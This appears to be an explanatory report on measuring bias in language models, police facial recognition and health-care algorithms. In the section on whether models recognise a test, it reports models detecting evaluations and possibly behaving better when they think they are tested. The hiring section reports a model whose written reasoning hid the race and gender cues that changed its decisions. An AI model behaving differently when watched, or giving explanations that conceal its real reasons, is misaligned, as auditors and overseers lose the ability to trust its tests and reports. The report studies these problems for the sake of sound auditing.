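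The first was an association test. Its score adds the shares of each group's words that fit the stereotype and subtracts 1, so 0 means no lean and 1 means a complete one. In one answer about school subjects, GPT-4 gave "girl" five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" five sciences and two humanities, which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A single list like this is weak evidence, since tossing a coin for each of the 14 subjects would produce at least ten stereotypical pairings about 9% of the time. But in another answer GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", which coin tosses would do on average once in 65,536 attempts.

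In the second test, which measured bias in decisions, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then had to recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It recommended the white candidate for the executive job more often. Each test found a significant bias on 19 of the 21 topics, though on sexual orientation the models favoured gay people.

GPT-4 did much better when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time. It answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science, and 100% of the time for the humanities. A yes-or-no question can hide a preference because the model can approve everyone, while a forced choice can make a slight preference look strong. Suppose a model in effect rates one candidate 8.1 and another 8.0, and approves anyone above 5. It will approve both if asked about them separately, but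 if it has to choose, it will pick the first every time. The forced choice shows the direction of the preference but very little about its size, though it is still the more relevant test for an employer with one vacancy.

Association scores also predicted GPT-4's decisions. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high at a score of 1 as at a score of 0, a difference that would turn a 50% chance into a 73% chance. GPT-4 completed both tasks in a single prompt, so its first answer could have influenced its second, which weakens this evidence. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that their decision tasks closely mirror the word lists and may not resemble real use.

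All eight models are now old. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeats the association test on newer models, using 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent bias. It runs the test with and without reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers.

| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
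|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two different OpenAI models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. The Claude result better isolates the effect of reasoning, because Apsel and Jones could switch it on and off in the same model. Two auditors of Claude Opus 4.1 could therefore reach very different verdicts if only one had reasoning switched on, and neither might think to report the setting.

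In a second experiment, Apsel and Jones used neutral words, such as "cause" and "restore", that tend to appear near unpleasant or pleasant words. Reasoning did not weaken these associations in any model. This suggests that reasoning leads some models to apply what they learned in training about social stereotypes, rather than loosening associations in general. Apsel and Jones leave open whether the models became less biased or only scored better on this task.

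### Adding realistic details to a hiring test

Unlike the previous comparisons, which changed the kind of question, Karvonen and Marks's *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) kept the question the same and added detail. Karvonen and Marks took real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a long statement of fairness principles.

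When the prompt contained nothing else, these instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added the name, location and culture of a real company, taken from its public careers page. With details from Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points between Black and white candidates. Among the open models they tested (Gemma 2, two sizes of Gemma 3 and Mistral Small), Mistral's gap rose from 2 points to 11. All of these models would have passed a bias audit that used only the plain version of the prompt.

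The gaps were hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to reason before answering, the gap disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone, and a model that does that will show almost no gap in interview rates even if it favors one group.

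Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Yet Bai and colleagues had found that GPT-4 steered Black candidates towards secretarial work, and they reported similar biases in GPT-4o. Both results can be right, because a model can favour a Black applicant when deciding whom to interview and still link Black people with low-status jobs when assigning two people to two roles. Averaging the tests into one fairness score could cancel out the two biases, as can happen with opposite biases in subgroups.

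Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed any of this. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. The model did not mention race or gender in its reasoning for any of them.

When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added an alumni group at either a historically Black or a mostly white university, the open models still showed a gap, favouring candidates from the Black universities. A university also indicates prestige and region, so this result alone doesn't prove that race was the cause. But the researchers had separately found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished Black from white people in invented prompts. Setting that pattern, and a similar one for gender, to a neutral midpoint greatly reduced the university gap, which is fairly good evidence that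 the models were inferring race. Across all their tests of open models, this intervention kept the gaps below 2.5 points and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

The "realistic" test still differed from real hiring. For instance, it usually left out a detailed job description. The gaps may therefore be larger or smaller in practice.

### Whether models recognise a test

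Models may behave better on plain prompts because they recognise them as tests. Karvonen and Marks did not examine this, and the company details may have affected their results for another reason. But several studies from 2026 make the idea worth taking seriously.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the most advanced models can often detect when they are being evaluated. Researchers measure this ability by mixing test transcripts with transcripts of ordinary use. It is hard to say which models are best at it, because Li and colleagues found that the ranking could change depending on which model wrote the ordinary transcripts.

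*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines six open models, including versions of Qwen, Olmo and Gemma. In all six, a simple classifier using the model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. That doesn't mean the models act on the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, finds that recognising a test and changing behaviour because of it don't always occur together.

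*Value Leakage* (2026) reports the experiment closest to a bias test, though "bias" there means a model's own values slanting its answers, not unequal treatment of groups. Adding a sentence to every prompt telling the model that it was being evaluated greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models shown. The paper draws the reassuring conclusion that the bias measured without this sentence was probably not a product of models suspecting a test, since telling them should then have changed nothing. The added sentence may simply have acted as an instruction to be careful.

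So a model's recognition that it is being tested could distort tests of group bias, but these studies don't establish that it has. Karvonen and Marks's prompts would be a good way to check. If telling a model that the realistic version is a test closed the gap, and telling it that the plain version is real opened one, recognition would be a likely explanation.

OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, its safety testing report for the model, suggests that basing tests on real conversations could reduce the problem. OpenAI had another model search GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how it would be graded. On a set of alignment tests, such reasoning was more common than in the previous model, GPT-5.5, but it was very rare on prompts that simulated real use. The search covered only what the model wrote down.

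### How ChatGPT answers users with different names

OpenAI already had a bias test of that kind. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and in 2024 it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took the opening messages of real conversations, generated answers as if the user had a typically male or female name, and had GPT-4o compare the answers. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini.

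GPT-4o, the grader, classified nearly any difference between answers as a harmful stereotype when the team labeled which one had gone to a woman, and it often did so again after they swapped the labels. The team therefore hid the labels and asked which answer, if either, would be the stereotypical one to give a woman.

The team also had to allow for chance. One user had asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT chose each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of random pairs would give teaching projects to the woman and engineering projects to the man, and another quarter would do the reverse. The team subtracted the second rate from the first, which would give zero in this case. ChatGPT's actual answers to the ECE question did vary with the name, but the difference vanished when the team changed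 "5" to "some" in the request.

On a random sample of English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2%, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task. An average over all chats dilutes such differences because most requests leave little room for stereotyping.

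The low rate measures only how a user's name changes the answer to a single English message. Eloundou and colleagues point out that groups differ in how they write and what they ask about, as well as in their names, and they cite research in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to people with limited English. These people would get the same poor answers whatever name the researchers gave them.

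The metric also counts identical answers as free of stereotypes by definition. If ChatGPT told every user the same demeaning story about an ethnic group, the rate would be zero because users were treated equally, even though the people in the story would have reason to complain.

The results on race are less reliable because GPT-4o's ratings matched human ratings less closely. The correlation between the two was 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and white names, and only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white names. For Hispanic and white names, GPT-4o's ratings and human ratings agreed on the direction of the difference just 42% of the time. Models from Anthropic and Meta were not substantially better graders overall. Bai and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 largely failed to detect the bias in its own answers to their tests.

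OpenAI still used a version of this test for GPT-5.6. According to the system card, the test has more than 600 prompts, chosen because GPT-4o mini had shown a lot of bias on them. It compares only male and female names and again uses GPT-4o as the grader. OpenAI picked the prompts to be about ten times harder than ordinary ones, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in normal use.

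Choosing prompts this way favours newer models. Some prompts will have made the list partly because GPT-4o mini happened to do badly on them, so another model would probably do better on the same list even if it were equally biased overall. The prompts that the other model handles worst might not be on the list. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks GPT-4o mini's particular faults, but weaker evidence that it has no others.

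### Counting stereotypes and measuring harm

Even a more accurate stereotype rate wouldn't measure how the stereotypes affect people. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine the real-world effects of the differences they found. *Bias in AI systems* gives the same warning about a benchmark in which five American crowd workers rate each answer. Its scores measure how often people perceive a stereotype, not how much harm results.

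A benchmark can also miscount stereotypes. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four benchmarks built from pairs of contrasting sentences. The benchmarks often lacked a clear statement of what they measured, and contained ambiguities and unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is. Suppose a pair contrasts "The Norwegian exported salmon" with "The Ethiopian exported salmon". A model may assign the first sentence a higher probability only because Norway exports a lot of salmon. If the benchmark counts this as stereotyping, it will penalise models for reflecting facts, and a high score will be as hard to interpret as a low one.

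Better items would solve that problem, but a larger one would remain, because a stereotype is not in itself a harm under Emily Corvi and colleagues' 2025 speech-act taxonomy. The taxonomy is based on the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker does in saying something, such as warning or insulting, and the effect on the listener, such as fright or laughter. A benchmark can count acts, but the same act can have different effects. A story with a Black burglar may strengthen a child's prejudice but have no effect on a teacher who asked for examples of stereotypes to discuss in class.

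Small differences are even harder to judge. In about 53% of comparisons between stories by GPT-4o mini, the grader picked the one written for the woman as having more female pronouns for the main character. Nobody could notice this in a single chat, and many users may like to read about characters of their own gender. Whether it harms anyone depends on how years of such stories affect readers, which counting pronouns can't establish.

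Jennifer Chien and David Danks argued in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (2024) that definitions of representational harm should cover effects on people's thoughts and feelings as well as their behavior. To measure such effects, researchers might randomly assign people to read stereotyped or neutral answers about a social group over several weeks, then compare their beliefs about the group and, for members of the group, about themselves. Such a study would require psychologists and take much longer than a benchmark, which can run overnight.

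A model's output may also be wrong apart from its effects. On Hellman's account of demeaning acts, an output that called a group stupid would wrong the group's members even if every reader dismissed it, and an experiment on readers would find no effect. A count of demeaning outputs would be better evidence here, provided that the person deciding what to count understood the context. Critics who say that benchmarks miss representational harm should therefore specify whether they mean the effects or the insult, since the two require different evidence.

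Emma Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate systems built on language models, and found that they often couldn't use the published instruments for measuring representational harm. Some instruments didn't measure what the practitioners needed to know, and practical and institutional barriers kept them from using others that would have been useful. Twelve interviews can't show how common these problems are, but they suggest that publishing another benchmark won't necessarily change what companies measure.

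### What controlled tests do well

Other controlled tests revealed most of the failures described here. Karvonen and Marks could attribute the bias to the company details because they had first run the same résumés without them. A rejected applicant's complaint could not have separated the effect of her name from that of her experience.

Users' testimony is particularly weak evidence about the biases in the OpenAI study, because a user named Ashley never sees the answer that a user named Brian would have received. Even someone who read every explanation Claude 4 Sonnet gave for its hiring decisions would have found no mention of race.

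These tests are also cheap to repeat, so developers can check each new version for returning faults before release. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Gender stereotype ratings were roughly 3 to 12 times lower afterward across the tasks they examined. If a later change to the training undid part of that improvement, developers could detect it with the same test. Low statistical power is seldom a serious obstacle, since developers can usually generate another thousand answers for very little money.

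This makes a strong case for running such tests, but a weaker one for certifying a model based on a single test. Another thousand answers to the plain hiring prompt would only have made Karvonen and Marks more confident that the gap was close to zero. Testing the same résumés with and without company details, with reasoning on and off, and with one candidate or two would be more informative than a larger sample. Developers can also use complaints to choose new prompts, since users will run into situations that testers did not think of.

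## Field tests of police facial recognition: few errors and conflicting findings

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with photographs of people the police want to find. British forces often run it from a marked van in a busy street. Researchers have tested it by sending volunteers past the cameras, and police forces publish counts of the errors they notice in ordinary use. Because errors are rare, it is hard to tell whether they affect some groups more than others.

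### How researchers score the cameras

Before a deployment, officers load a watchlist of photographs of people such as suspects, people wanted by the courts and missing children. The software scores how closely each passing face resembles the photographs. If the best score reaches the match threshold set by the force, the system alerts an operator, who compares the two pictures before officers approach anyone.

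The true positive identification rate is the share of passes by people on the watchlist that trigger a correct alert. The false positive identification rate is the share of passes by people not on the watchlist that trigger an alert. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. A longer watchlist raises the false positive rate roughly in proportion, because the software compares each face with more people. At a rate of 1 in 6,000, a camera that scans 30,000 people in a day will wrongly flag about five.

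A threshold is meaningful only for the product it was tested on. Essex Police once promised to set its system "at 0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that the figure came from a test of another company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

### Seven people in the 2023 test

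The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, ran that other test for London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how 405 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, made about 4,000 walks past police cameras in London and Cardiff. To produce enough errors to study, NPL replayed the video against 178,000 custody photographs, a list about 20 times longer than any the police had used.

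At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised volunteers on the watchlist 89% of the time. When NPL took them off the list, the system wrongly flagged them on 0.3% of walks, a rate that would be about 1 in 6,000 with a list of 10,000 photographs. The twelve false alerts involved seven people, of whom four were Asian, three were Black and none were white, although white volunteers made 45% of the walks. Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance. At a threshold of 0.56, the system wrongly flagged 33 people, of whom 22 were Black, eight Asian and three white, and this imbalance was significant.

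Under NPL's criteria, a system is equitable if the difference between groups is not statistically significant. A system that makes very few errors in a test will therefore usually pass, because the test has too little statistical power to detect a difference. NPL applied the same rule to correct identifications. The system recognised Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90% of the time. This difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), so NPL classed the system as equitable, although the figures are consistent both with no gap and with a gap of about 14 percentage points.

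The police summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), states that at some settings there is "no statistical significance between demographic performance". This is accurate, but readers could easily think NPL had shown that the technology performed equally well across groups. Pete Fussey, a criminologist who studies police use of the technology, objected in 2025 that seven cases cannot support such a conclusion.

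He is right, and if anything the seven cases suggest that false matches are related to ethnicity. If they were unrelated, the chance that none of the seven people would be white is 0.55^7, or about 1.5%. This is weak evidence on its own because the comparison was chosen after seeing the results, but the clear imbalance at 0.56 makes it harder to dismiss.

At the 0.64 setting there were no false alerts, and Mansfield describes the false positive rate as zero for every group. But with no false match among 111 Black volunteers, the rule of three implies that up to 2.7% of Black people could still be prone to one at that setting with such a large watchlist. Counting walks instead of people would give a much lower but misleading limit, because the same person tends to trigger the same error repeatedly.

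The police would have a stronger case if they argued that the gap is small. Using results from still photographs, NPL estimated that at a threshold of 0.6, with a watchlist of 10,000 resembling the Met's, the system would wrongly flag about 1 in 4,300 Black men and fewer than 1 in 10,000 white men. Whether that difference is tolerable depends on what happens to the people the system flags.

### Ten false alerts in London

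In 2025 the Met reported ten false alerts among more than three million scanned faces. Eight of the ten involved Black people. The figures don't include how many of the scanned faces belonged to Black people, so they can't be used on their own to compare false positive rates by race.

The ten cases still support a limited inference. Assume­d independence and equal error rates would give at least a 5% chance of eight or more Black people among the ten only if at least about half of everyone scanned was Black. About 13.5% of Londoners were Black in the 2021 census. The share passing the cameras could be well above that, since police send the vans to particular areas, but half would be surprising.

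If it really were half, the software would look fairer and the choice of locations would need explaining. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) makes the point that where police deploy the cameras can burden marginalised communities even if the technology has no bias. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), the London Assembly member Garbett argues that the Met already uses the technology disproportionately against Black people and other ethnic minorities.

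The makeup of the watchlist could also cause the disparity. Strangers of the same ethnicity and sex tend to look more alike than other strangers do, so a list with many photographs of Black people gives a Black passer-by more chances of a false match. Even software that handled every pair of faces equally well could therefore wrongly flag Black people more often.

### Two tests of the Essex system

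Essex Police uses software from the Israeli company Corsight, with a threshold of 55 out of 100. Two tests of it appeared in March 2026. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of Cambridge University had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) ran its 2022 footage of 401 volunteers through the software and published the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

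At the same threshold, the system recognised 50.7% of people on the watchlist in the Cambridge test and 89% in NPL's. This difference is far larger than any that either team found between ethnic groups. Differences in cameras, crowds and light probably explain much of it, since NPL's own figure varied from 84% to 93% between deployments. A rate measured in Piccadilly Circus may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in Chelmsford.

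Both teams found that the system recognised Black people on the watchlist more often than white people. The difference was statistically significant in the Cambridge study, and Detective Superintendent Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, puts it at about ten more correct identifications per 100 people. In NPL's test, the system recognised 91% of Black volunteers and 88% of white volunteers. The gap was wider between Black men (94%) and white men (86%), but NPL called neither difference significant.

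The two findings conflict less than they appear to. NPL compared all six combinations of ethnicity and gender at once, which gave a p-value of 0.15. Comparing only Black men with white men, using NPL's published standard errors, gives a p-value of about 0.002. Six groups form 15 possible pairs, so one pair might look unequal by chance, but multiplying the p-value by 15 to correct for this still gives only about 0.04. NPL offers another partial explanation, that more Black volunteers came on the day the system worked best.

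In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be identified if he is Black. Nobody has a right to evade arrest, so the complaint is purely comparative, like that of a speeding driver whom police stop while letting other speeders go.

Both tests produced few false matches. Cambridge recorded six, four of them involving Black people, who made up 23.8% of the observations. According to passages quoted in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, the Cambridge team thought the imbalance "unlikely to be due to chance alone" but called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive". If false matches were independent and equally likely for everyone observed, the chance that four or more of the six would involve Black people would be about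 3%.

Independence matters here because each actor walked past many times. If two people had caused all four of those matches, the right comparison would be two or more people out of four, which would happen by chance about 24% of the time.

NPL's results show how the verdict changes with the threshold. The rates below are for a watchlist of 180,000.

| Threshold | False alerts | People affected | Black | Asian | White | Ethnic gap significant? |
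|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | – | – | 6.98% | 3.27% | 0.30% | Yes |
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 3.52% | 0.71% | 0.12% | Yes |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 1.71% | 0.20% | 0.00% | Yes |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.00% | No |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% | No |

Black volunteers had the highest rate at every threshold in the table. When the threshold rises from 50 to 55, the gap is no longer significant, but the number of people affected also falls from ten to three. NPL acknowledges that there are too few alerts at 55 to reveal a difference between groups, but still classes the system as equitable at that setting.

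The three people were a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. NPL's rates imply that the woman caused five of the seven alerts, on about ten walks, a concentration that an average does not show. A shorter watchlist would probably leave out the person she resembles, but if it didn't, the system might flag her about every other time she walked past.

As with the Met's software, the small size of the gap is a better defence than its lack of statistical significance. Essex watchlists contain about 2,000 photographs, so NPL's figure for Black people at 55 would fall to about 1 in 17,000. Even with a generous margin of error, it would be well below the limit of 1 in 1,000 that police guidance suggests.

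The force can't easily remove both gaps by moving the threshold. According to Essex Police, the Cambridge report suggested a threshold below 55. In NPL's data, lowering the threshold to 40 narrows the gap in correct identification between Black and white men from 8 points to 4.5, but it raises the false positive rate for Black women from 0.8% to 10%, while the rate for white women reaches only 0.2%.

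### What Essex Police made of the results

Essex Police had paused its deployments in August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days and the Cambridge findings on correct identification. In its May 2026 statement, *Live Facial Recognition*, the force wrote that neither study had found evidence that the algorithm "disproportionately or excessively falsely identifies individuals".

That is wrong as written. NPL found a significant ethnic gap in false alerts at settings of 50 and below, and classed the system as not equitable at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000. The Cambridge team reported an imbalance that it thought was unlikely to be due to chance alone. Jennings's assessment nonetheless summarises the Cambridge result as "Disparity doesn't exist in incorrect identification." The force could accurately have written that NPL found no significant gap at 55, the setting the force uses, and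 that false alerts at that setting were rare in both tests.

The force's operational records also have problems. Jennings counts four false alerts among 2,586,230 faces up to the pause. The force's website gives the same four alerts and the same 76 deployments but puts the number of faces at "more than 108,000", which would make the error rate about 24 times higher. The website also attributes all four false alerts to poor-quality watchlist images. But Jennings describes one of the images as being of reasonable quality and says that another, a side view of a missing child, was well above the recommended file size.

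The system matched that side view to the wrong person with a score of 75. No false alert in NPL's test scored above 61, but raising the threshold to that level would not have prevented this error. NPL had used only custody photographs, which mostly show people from the front, while police searching for a missing child may have to use whatever picture they have.

### 353,000 faces without a false match

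Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement that the system then scanned 353,000 faces with no false matches.

By the rule of three, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 1 in 118,000. That is reassuring for the crowd as a whole, but the rate for a small minority within it could be much higher. If one in 25 scans were of Black people, the record would contain about 14,000 scans of them, and their false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 4,700.

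The clean record is compatible with the gap that NPL measured, because a mostly white crowd produces few false alerts even if the system is much worse at telling Black people apart. Suppose Black and Asian people each made up one in 25 of those scanned, and NPL's rates at 55 held in Essex with a watchlist of 2,000. The force should then expect about one false alert in 353,000 scans, and would have about a 37% chance of seeing none.

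A finding of "no false match" also depends on who checks the alerts. In sixteen deployments listed on the force's website in June 2026, the system raised 145 alerts, and the force recorded every one as correct. Officers made 118 "positive interventions" and one incorrect one, in which they apparently approached someone wrongly after an alert that counts as correct. It seems that nobody confirmed the other 26 matches by speaking to the person.

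### Shaun Thompson's stop

Shaun Thompson is a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that supports young people in areas affected by violence. In February 2024 a Met camera near London Bridge matched him to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him, questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), he says the stop left him distressed, angry and afraid it would happen again.

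An error rate can count Thompson as one false alert, the same as a passer-by whom an operator rules out at a glance. Police could describe the harm better, without comparing groups, by also recording details such as how long each stop lasts and whether officers demand fingerprints. A white man whom officers treated the same way would have the same complaint about having to prove that he wasn't somebody else.

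A higher threshold doesn't always protect relatives of people on a watchlist from false matches. Mansfield's volunteers included identical twins, who scored between 0.7 and 0.8 when compared with each other, well above a threshold of 0.6. Fraternal twins scored no higher than strangers. An average over the whole crowd doesn't show the risk to these relatives.

### Staying away from a protest

Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, says that cameras at demonstrations may discourage people from attending. In May 2026, the Met used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026).

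Someone who stays at home never passes the camera, so neither identification rate includes her. Better accuracy wouldn't necessarily reassure her, because she may fear that the police will identify her correctly. But we can't tell from Carlo's opinion how many people stay away. To find out, researchers could ask people whether they would attend the same march with and without cameras, or compare turnout at similar events.

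### Being scanned at all

Before the pause, Essex Police scanned about 21,600 faces for every arrest. Nearly all of those people had done nothing to attract attention, and a perfectly accurate system would have scanned them too.

The police reply that the intrusion is slight. The system deletes the biometric data of anyone it doesn't match almost immediately and blurs their faces on the operator's screen, though Essex Police keeps ordinary video for up to 31 days. The force compares the system to an officer standing in a high street with a dossier of 1,000 photographs. The comparison is fair for a single glance but less convincing for the whole operation, since no officer could check 30,000 faces in a day against every photograph.

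The public-safety case is substantial. Essex Police credits the system with finding missing people and with over 120 arrests, some for robbery and serious sexual offences. Wilding and Booth cite a Home Office figure of more than 1,300 arrests in London between January 2024 and September 2025, for crimes including rape and domestic abuse. Big Brother Watch objects that the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime, but arresting a wanted rapist matters to his victims even if the town's crime rate doesn't change.

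Defenders also point out that people are bad at matching faces. Policing Insight cites two standard tests in which people deciding whether two photographs showed the same person were wrong in up to 32.5% and 34% of cases. These error rates are a good reason to prefer the software to an officer with a dossier, but also a reason to doubt the operator's visual check, which the police present as a safeguard against the software's mistakes.

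Someone who objects to being scanned may worry more about who can extend the watchlist than about who is on it today. The government plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* quotes the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, describing an earlier ambition for technology in criminal justice, "that the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". Whether this power amounts to domination depends largely on the rules that bind the police.

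### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Carlo challenged those rules in court, arguing that the policy the Met adopted in September 2024 leaves officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for, so any interference with privacy, expression and assembly lacks a proper basis in law. They did not argue that live facial recognition is unlawful in principle or that the Met's use of it is disproportionate.

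On 21 April 2026 the High Court unanimously dismissed the claim. The policy allows deployments only in crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security operations such as those at major events, or when intelligence suggests a wanted person will be at a particular place. It also limits who may go on a watchlist and requires senior authorisation and an assessment of proportionality, including any chilling effect on protest. The judges held these constraints were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

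The ruling is evidence against the claim that Met officers are allowed to point the cameras wherever they like, but it is weaker evidence about what they do in practice, because the judges examined a written policy. They refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covers and how effective the cameras are, holding that these did not help resolve the legal question. The ruling also did not assess the rules in force when officers stopped Thompson, seven months before the Met adopted the new policy.

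The court also did not find that the system is free of discrimination. The claimants did not challenge the policy under the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. Their lawyers raised the risk to ethnic minorities only to support their argument about arbitrary power. On the evidence before them, the judges were not persuaded that this concern made the policy unlawful. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that the narrow framing of the case left significant questions unanswered.

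A claim under the equality duty could have put different evidence before the court, such as the ethnicity of the people the Met had wrongly flagged and what the force had done to investigate it. The claimants would not have had to prove that the software is biased. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased.

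## Outcome records of deployed systems: health care, ride-hailing, hiring, advertising and welfare

Hospitals, employers and welfare offices keep records of the people their software scores and what happened to them afterwards. These records often cover many thousands of people and describe decisions with real consequences. But organisations record what they need for their own purposes, so researchers can usually compare groups only on that information.

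### Equal spending and unequal illness

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital to examine one widely used product. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year.

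The software predicted each patient's costs for the following year without using race. The hospital treated the predicted cost as a measure of medical need, and patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the programme.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average spending, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
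| Chronic conditions, at the cutoff for the programme | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was well calibrated as a prediction of spending, but it badly understated Black patients' need. Black patients at the cutoff had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients there, and more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but some patients find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and Obermeyer and colleagues also point to mistrust of doctors and to doctors' own bias.

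Comparing selection rates would have been even more misleading, because an auditor might have concluded that the tool favoured Black patients when it selected them less often than their health warranted. Black patients made up 11.9% of the records and 17.7% of those above the cutoff, so they qualified about 1.6 times as often as white patients, but they were also much sicker on average.

Obermeyer and colleagues could see this only because the hospital gave them diagnoses and laboratory results as well as scores and bills. But a condition counts only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so if Black patients saw doctors less often, the true difference in health may be larger. The records also don't show how much each patient would have gained from the programme, so they can't test the hospitals' plausible assumption that the sickest patients gain most.

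The best-known figure from the study by Obermeyer and colleagues is their estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. They simulated this by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. The simulation relied on patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no tool has in advance, and it never brought in sicker white patients from below the cutoff. Their experiments with new prediction models are a better guide than the simulation to what a hospital could achieve. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients ranked by a model trained to predict spending, and 26.7% when the model was trained to predict chronic conditions. The second model was worse at finding expensive patients, the ones a hospital would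 want if its aim was to save money.

Review by doctors did little to raise the share of Black patients in the programme. The software referred everyone with a score above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who could recommend them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

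The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost. In a test on existing data, the new score reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%, but the test doesn't show how many hospitals now choose patients differently. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools.

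*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that spending would have passed a conventional validity check as a measure of health need. That is probably true of a check on all patients together, since sicker people generally cost more. But comparing a score with another measure of the same construct, separately for each group, is also a fairly ordinary validity check, and Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem that way. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that identified the less biased outcome in the same kind of data using only 1,024 patients, though the method can choose only among recorded outcomes.

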